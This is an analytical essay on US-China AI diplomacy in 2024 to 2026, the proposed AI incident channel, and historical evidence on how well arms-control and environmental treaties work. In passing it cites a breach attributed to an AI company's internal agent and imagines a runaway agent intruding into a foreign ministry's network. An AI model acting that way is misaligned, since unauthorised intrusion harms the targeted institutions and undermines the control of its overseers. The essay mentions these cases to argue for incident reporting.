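Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters. The penalty would then be immediate and require no vote, but either country could also cripple the other's AI industry by mistake or during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement. With only two powers in charge, that safeguard would again give each a veto.

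## Will the United States and China agree?

A limit on frontier AI could work without most countries, but not without the United States or China. Together they produce most of the world's notable AI models and hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If both accepted a limit, they could apply it to nearly every frontier developer through their own laws. If only one accepted it, the other could carry on, and no third country is strong enough to stop it.

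China has far fewer chips than the United States, but its agreement is essential. Its developers are probably only months behind, and many of them publish their models' weights. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) contrasts the American effort to build the most advanced models with China's effort to get cheap, open models adopted around the world. It also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but isn't yet necessary. Sacks would settle for the two presidents acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, and they have now gone slightly further than that.

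### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments announced no second round before President Biden left office.

When Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed in one sentence that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and China now joined them. Both governments published the sentence in almost the same words, which makes it the best-documented understanding on AI between the two presidents. But it doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it, and neither government had wanted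 to give this decision to a machine.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a new doctrine for the relationship. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and credited the meeting with giving AI a more pragmatic place in talks between the two countries.

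The next AI talks took place just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held them during a round of trade negotiations. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese trade officials are now heavily involved. This helps because trade negotiators meet often and have deadlines. However, it also makes AI safety easier to trade for a tariff cut, or to set aside during a dispute over soybeans.

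After the summit, each government published its own account of the agreement. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI" and puts the next exchange "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that both governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

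The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. China's texts suggest that it did not agree to this. The state news agency Xinhua's announcement of the deal, *Urgent* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua's Korean-language account of the next summit two months later, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자* (2026), uses "AI" for Xi's remarks and "SI" for Trump's.

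The difference would matter in a treaty, though it hardly matters in conversation, since everyone there knows what Trump means. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" doesn't yet apply to anything. A treaty would need one definition that means the same in English and Chinese.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

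On 10 November Bessent described American aims for the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel the countries could use to warn each other of serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

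An exchange of testing methods would be valuable because China doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. But it would be hard to do well, because a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons reveals something about how to make them, and a method for drawing out a model's full abilities can help a competitor improve its own model.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They published no joint text on AI. The results come from three separate accounts, which don't match:

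- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain always under human control.
- Trump told NBC that both leaders were strongly interested in the subject and favoured at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
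- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent's claim would be the most important if China confirmed it, since it goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But his descriptions of it differ, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that both sides opposed launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first version could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might only require a general to approve a campaign in which thousands of drones choose targets.

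"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who has four seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it.

Xinhua's accounts of the meeting don't mention military decisions. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent described, and China may prefer not to publish details. Still, when only one government reports an understanding, the other can easily back out of it. Other countries should treat it for now as an American official's description of a conversation.

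| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Faster military crisis communications | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| The term "super intelligence" | Agreed, says the White House | Official texts still say "AI" |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not in Xinhua's accounts |
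| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump says both leaders want them | Not in Xinhua's accounts |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Xi spoke only of human control in general |

By early December neither government had published rules for the incident channel or a text on military AI. It is also unclear whether they held the dialogue they had promised for November. The Korea Times interpreted the promise as referring to the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the dialogue was part of an hour in which the presidents, speaking through interpreters, also discussed trade, Taiwan, drugs and Iran.

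Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the missing details would fit naturally there. Trump has shifted a little, from being reluctant to add any guardrails in September to wanting a minimum by November.

### What the incident channel still needs

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also haven't said which office will answer or what it must do next.

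These details would matter in an incident like the Medicare breach. Suppose an American company's internal AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network. Chinese security staff would see an attack coming from American servers and would have no quick way to tell whether a runaway agent or a spy agency was behind it. A prompt warning from Washington might prevent retaliation.

However, the United States can warn China only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after the company's security team had documented it, and the United States still has no federal frontier AI law that would require a company to report such an event. Without that law, American officials could go weeks without sending a warning through the channel, while Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions.

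Beijing would also have to believe the warning, and a spy agency caught hacking would want to blame an AI accident too. The Americans could support their account with the agent's logs, but these might reveal how the model works or what else the agent had been doing. The two governments should agree in advance on what evidence to send, perhaps starting with the time of the intrusion, the addresses it came from and proof that the company has stopped the agent.

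Older hotlines offer some guidance. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Officials therefore knew what to report and how soon. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up centres staffed around the clock. The American experience with China is less encouraging. After US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's request for a call.

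A workable AI channel would need at least a duty officer in each capital, a short list of incidents that require a warning, and a promise to acknowledge each message within about an hour. The list could start with an AI system that its developer can no longer stop and an AI-driven intrusion into the other country's government or essential services. The two governments should be able to agree to this even if they mostly want to win, because it wouldn't require either country to slow down.

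### Rivalry continues

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best AI chip that China can buy with a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply.

The governments also accuse each other of acting in bad faith. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. China says the United States wants to suppress Chinese firms and create a monopoly. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and said attackers are using them. He considers this a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

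In September both governments attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for proposing to slow AI development. Trump called the fears behind such proposals a "sick conspiracy" to help China. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep the chip restrictions that slow China down.

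Of these disputes, the one over chip restrictions is the hardest to separate from safety. The restrictions help preserve an American lead, which makes it easier for the United States to pause without falling behind. They also convince many Chinese officials that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Washington could offer to relax some restrictions in return for inspections, though it isn't currently doing so, but it couldn't take the chips back if China later expelled the inspectors.

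Bessent argues that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, because neither country gains much from a war that a machine starts by mistake. The same reasoning applies to incident alerts and perhaps to the malicious use of AI. Xi said in September that the two countries should guard against such use together. The reasoning doesn't apply to a limit on training, which would restrict what they are competing over.

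### China's proposals for global rules

China presents itself as the power that wants global rules, which the US government rejects. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in that city. Xi promoted the idea to Pacific Rim leaders that November.

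Chinese officials also talk of working with the United States on such rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees and a *New York Times* columnist that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the new dialogue, suggests that the two countries work on limiting AI's uses, keeping systems controllable and handling sudden dangers. It also argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone, clearly a criticism of American chip policy.

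Foreign observers disagree about China's motives. The R Street Institute fears that China wants other countries to depend on its technology, while the Union of Concerned Scientists views its motives more favourably. An organisation devoted to wider access could help Chinese developers find users for their open models. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke in September of a "growing need" for cooperation, but he is retired, so his support does not commit Beijing to anything.

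Both views can be correct. A poor country may benefit from cheap models and training even if China offers them partly for influence. For catastrophic risk, China's motives matter less than the content of its proposals, and none of those described here would cap a training run or let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. China could make its proposals more convincing, without Washington's help, by getting its leading developers to publish safety frameworks. Three of them promised at Seoul to do this, but none of the three has done so.

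Smaller countries also have to consider that the United States may stay out of the new organisation. One group of governments would then test models together without China, and another would meet in Shanghai without the United States. Each might produce useful work, but neither could agree on a limit that binds both powers.

### What could middle powers do on their own?

Countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are often called middle powers, because they have large economies or diplomatic influence but cannot match the United States or China. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that democracies should work together on AI so that they do not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

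Countries other than the United States and China have little computing power of their own, but much more influence over the supply of chips. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, and two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. In theory, these three places could stop the growth of frontier AI almost everywhere.

They would find it very hard to use this power against the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support, South Korea hosts American troops, and ASML's machines contain American parts. A threat against China alone would be more credible, but Beijing would see it as another part of the American chip restrictions, and the United States, which has the most computing power, would be free to continue.

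Proposals for a coalition differ in their aims. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that members ban superintelligence projects at home and put increasing pressure on countries that pursue them, until the great powers agree to join. This follows the same logic as a treaty that restricts trade with outsiders, and it has the same weakness at the start. The first members would have to confront the world's two largest economies before they had enough partners to make the threat effective. If safety requires every state to hold back, the members' own bans would also achieve little until both powers agreed.

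*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build advanced AI. They would depend less on foreign companies and could negotiate from a stronger position. But matching what the largest American companies spend on infrastructure would be extremely expensive. The project would also add another developer near the frontier. Its members would have to show that they would accept stricter limits than the companies they were trying to match, and keep to those limits when they fell behind.

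A coalition that regulates sales is less ambitious but looks more practical. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could start with willing countries, and matching national laws could take effect once enough large markets had adopted them. Most users of the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, so the companies could lose many users if they were shut out of those markets. Such a coalition could probably get companies to report incidents, publish frameworks and give testers access. It could not stop a government from training a model for its own military, or a developer from giving away a model's weights.

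Middle powers can also bring the United States and China together. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions helped draw up shared priorities for AI safety research. Scientists can discuss how to test for loss of control without first settling who gets which chips, and their governments can adopt the results later.

As announced, the incident channel connects only the US and Chinese governments, so it would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Australia and other middle powers could now ask both governments to send them the same kind of warning when an American or Chinese system causes harm on their territory. If either refused, they could require the developer to send the warning as a condition of selling in their markets.

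## Do treaties work, and how long do they take?

Even if the United States and China agreed on a treaty to limit frontier AI, the treaty would have to change their behavior and take effect before the technology outgrew it. Researchers have measured the effects of treaties in other fields, with mostly discouraging results.

### What 53 treaties achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, is the broadest study of whether treaties work. Its title is its main finding. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*,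 that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare their results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

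Some treaties may even have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning a specific penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference, so requiring AI companies and governments only to report what they do may not make them behave better.

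But outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement comes from just two of 33 treaties, and those two probably differ from the rest in many ways. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but those without them worked too. Perhaps trade treaties need penalties less because a country can respond to a partner's cheating by raising its own tariffs.

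Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to work better than those negotiated by hundreds. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. Governments may also change their policies just before they sign so they can comply from the start.

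The main objection to all these results is that countries choose which treaties to negotiate and join. Governments that already intend to comply may be the most willing to join, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. In 2005, Jana von Stein argued that an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments to other countries mostly attracted states that would have complied anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract such states and still constrain them. A treaty can also look less effective than it is, because governments often negotiate treaties about problems that are getting worse.

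A Z-statistic depends on how much data a study has as well as on how large the effect is. Economists can follow trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. The researchers also left out treaties between only two countries, so their results are of little use for judging the American–Soviet arms treaties or a deal between Washington and Beijing. The study is a good reason to distrust an AI treaty with no penalties, but a much weaker reason to think that every AI treaty would fail.

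### Ozone: a treaty with something else to sell

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* calls it a notable exception among environmental treaties and credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

Money explains much of this success. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes too. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members. The threat of such a ban held Barrett's larger treaties together. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India joined only after governments agreed to create the fund.

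An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because so few companies make advanced chips, and it could offer poorer countries computing power instead of refrigerants. But unlike the chemical companies, a developer that gave up training more capable models would have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air, while a secret AI training run does not. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

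Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments could begin with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set up research but required no cuts. Finke thinks AI is improving too fast for that approach, so an AI treaty would need limits from its first day.

### Nuclear weapons: a treaty with unequal duties

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 helped keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend allies, which gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

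The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in exchange for the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

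For two decades, nuclear inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

Finke thinks governments accepted such intrusive inspections because they were frightened. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. The American and Chinese governments don't seem nearly that worried about AI.

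Like an AI treaty, the NPT covers a technology that a few countries lead, that has valuable civilian uses, and whose key materials are hard to make. But the NPT mostly bars countries from acquiring weapons they don't have. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain the leading countries, because they will probably build the most dangerous new models. A thief could also copy a model's weights over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium.

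### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Governments then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said inspections would not catch cheats and would put trade secrets at risk. Opponents of AI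 inspections could raise the same objections.

Biology is most like AI research, because a small team can do either in an ordinary building. The Soviet case is therefore a stronger warning about a ban on AI research than about a cap on computation in big data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and applies the same ban to every member. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect business secrets. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because companies in countries that did not join would lose some export markets.

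The Chemical Weapons Convention failed in Syria, which joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

This is the best of the four precedents for inspections, because private companies own most of the sites and have secrets to protect. But by the 1990s the major armies had little use for chemical weapons, and the industry could keep making nearly all its profitable products. A ban on using AI to make weapons would similarly leave frontier developers' main business alone, but a cap on training would restrict their main product, so they would have far more reason to oppose it.

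### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 after talks among 57 countries, according to IET's *UK signs first international legally binding treaty* (2024). The treaty covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

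Members must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. This includes protecting equality and privacy, being open about the use of AI, assessing risks, and giving people a remedy when AI violates their rights. For all other companies, a government need only "address risks and impacts" (as quoted by SecurityWeek) in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

Governments can decide how to regulate private companies under the convention. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main rules to them. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The same company could therefore face different duties in two member countries. The Council's parliamentary assembly had urged governments to apply the convention fully to companies, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

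The treaty has broad exemptions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes a "blanket exemption" for national security, which applies whatever type of organisation does the work. The treaty also excludes national defence. Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) explains that research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Because of that exception, the treaty might cover an internal agent that breaks into a government website, but Australia, which joined the talks, hasn't signed.

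The convention does very little about catastrophic risk. It sets no compute threshold, doesn't require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities and gives no authority the power to stop a training run. A government could read the general duty to manage risks as covering an AI-designed epidemic or a loss of control over AI, but the text doesn't require that reading. Secret military projects and unreleased models, which worry supporters of a frontier treaty most, would largely be exempt.

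By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last ratification it needs. If that came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect in April 2027.

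Even then, Hoffman's results suggest that we should expect only modest effects from the treaty. It is a human rights treaty negotiated by dozens of countries, and its members report to a conference of members but face no penalties.

### Treaty time and AI time

The table counts from the first formal talks or draft text aimed at each treaty. Those dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
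|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not in force | 2.4 | More than 4.6 |

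The Montreal Protocol looks quick partly because governments had already spent years on the Vienna Convention. It took seven years if you count from the start of those talks in January 1982. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the most thorough inspections, took by far the longest.

AI is changing much faster than this, and the pace is increasing. METR, an American evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

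By a rough calculation, a treaty's cap on computation could become much less strict in practice before the treaty takes effect. Suppose that governments chose a cap of 10^25 FLOP on the first day of talks and then moved as fast as they did on the Montreal Protocol, so that the treaty took effect 2.1 years later. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as in the MIRI draft, the cap would by then allow models as capable as those that had needed about 10^26 FLOP at the start. At the NPT's pace, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 140 by the time the treaty took effect.

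If algorithms also began to improve twice as fast, a hundredfold fall would fit within the Montreal timetable. This is only an illustration, because METR measured performance on tasks, not how fast algorithms improve. But negotiators would be unwise to set a number early and never revise it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can decide to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all of them after about six months, with no new ratifications. An AI treaty could let its members lower a compute cap in the same way, or it could schedule a reduction every year unless members voted against it.

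### Ways to save time

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) worked this way from January 1948, less than three months after governments finished the text, until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT reduced child labour and made migration to new members easier, two of the largest intended effects among studies of social outcomes and civil liberties.

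GATT's founders applied it provisionally, and promised to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. An AI treaty applied provisionally would have the same problem. A US president could hardly use it to halt a training run if no law gave the government that power, so supporters of a treaty have good reason to want national laws first. A state can also normally end provisional application just by notifying the others.

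A small group can move faster than a large one. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing test bans since 1958 and finished quickly because they left out underground tests, where they couldn't agree on inspections. France and China didn't join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

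For AI, the United States and China could similarly start with the largest declared data centres, which inspectors can already visit, and leave small clusters for later. This would not stop a country that cheated patiently, but it could begin years before anyone solves the harder problems of verification.

Drafts prepared in advance help most when a disaster suddenly makes governments willing to act. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The negotiators could build on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before, and the convention needed only three states to join before it took effect.

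An AI incident convention could be ready in the same way, with reporting duties like those in the model clause for national laws. Like the Chernobyl convention, it would require little of governments. After a crisis, governments might agree to a cap on AI training just as quickly, but they would need inspectors to check compliance.

Governments can sometimes use a treaty they already have. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Countries would only have to clarify that these texts require screening. Screening could reduce one of the worst risks from AI even if the rules don't mention AI, since someone who designed a pathogen with a model's help might still need to order the DNA. Even so, according to the article,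 consensus on new or expanded duties is likely to be difficult in today's politics.

Preparing inspectors takes longer than preparing a treaty's text. Governments set up a commission in 1993 to prepare for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It recruited and trained inspectors while countries were still ratifying the convention, so inspections could begin within months of it taking effect in April 1997. AI safety institutes could start preparing inspectors before any country signs an AI treaty, by training joint teams and practising inspections at data centres whose owners agree to take part.
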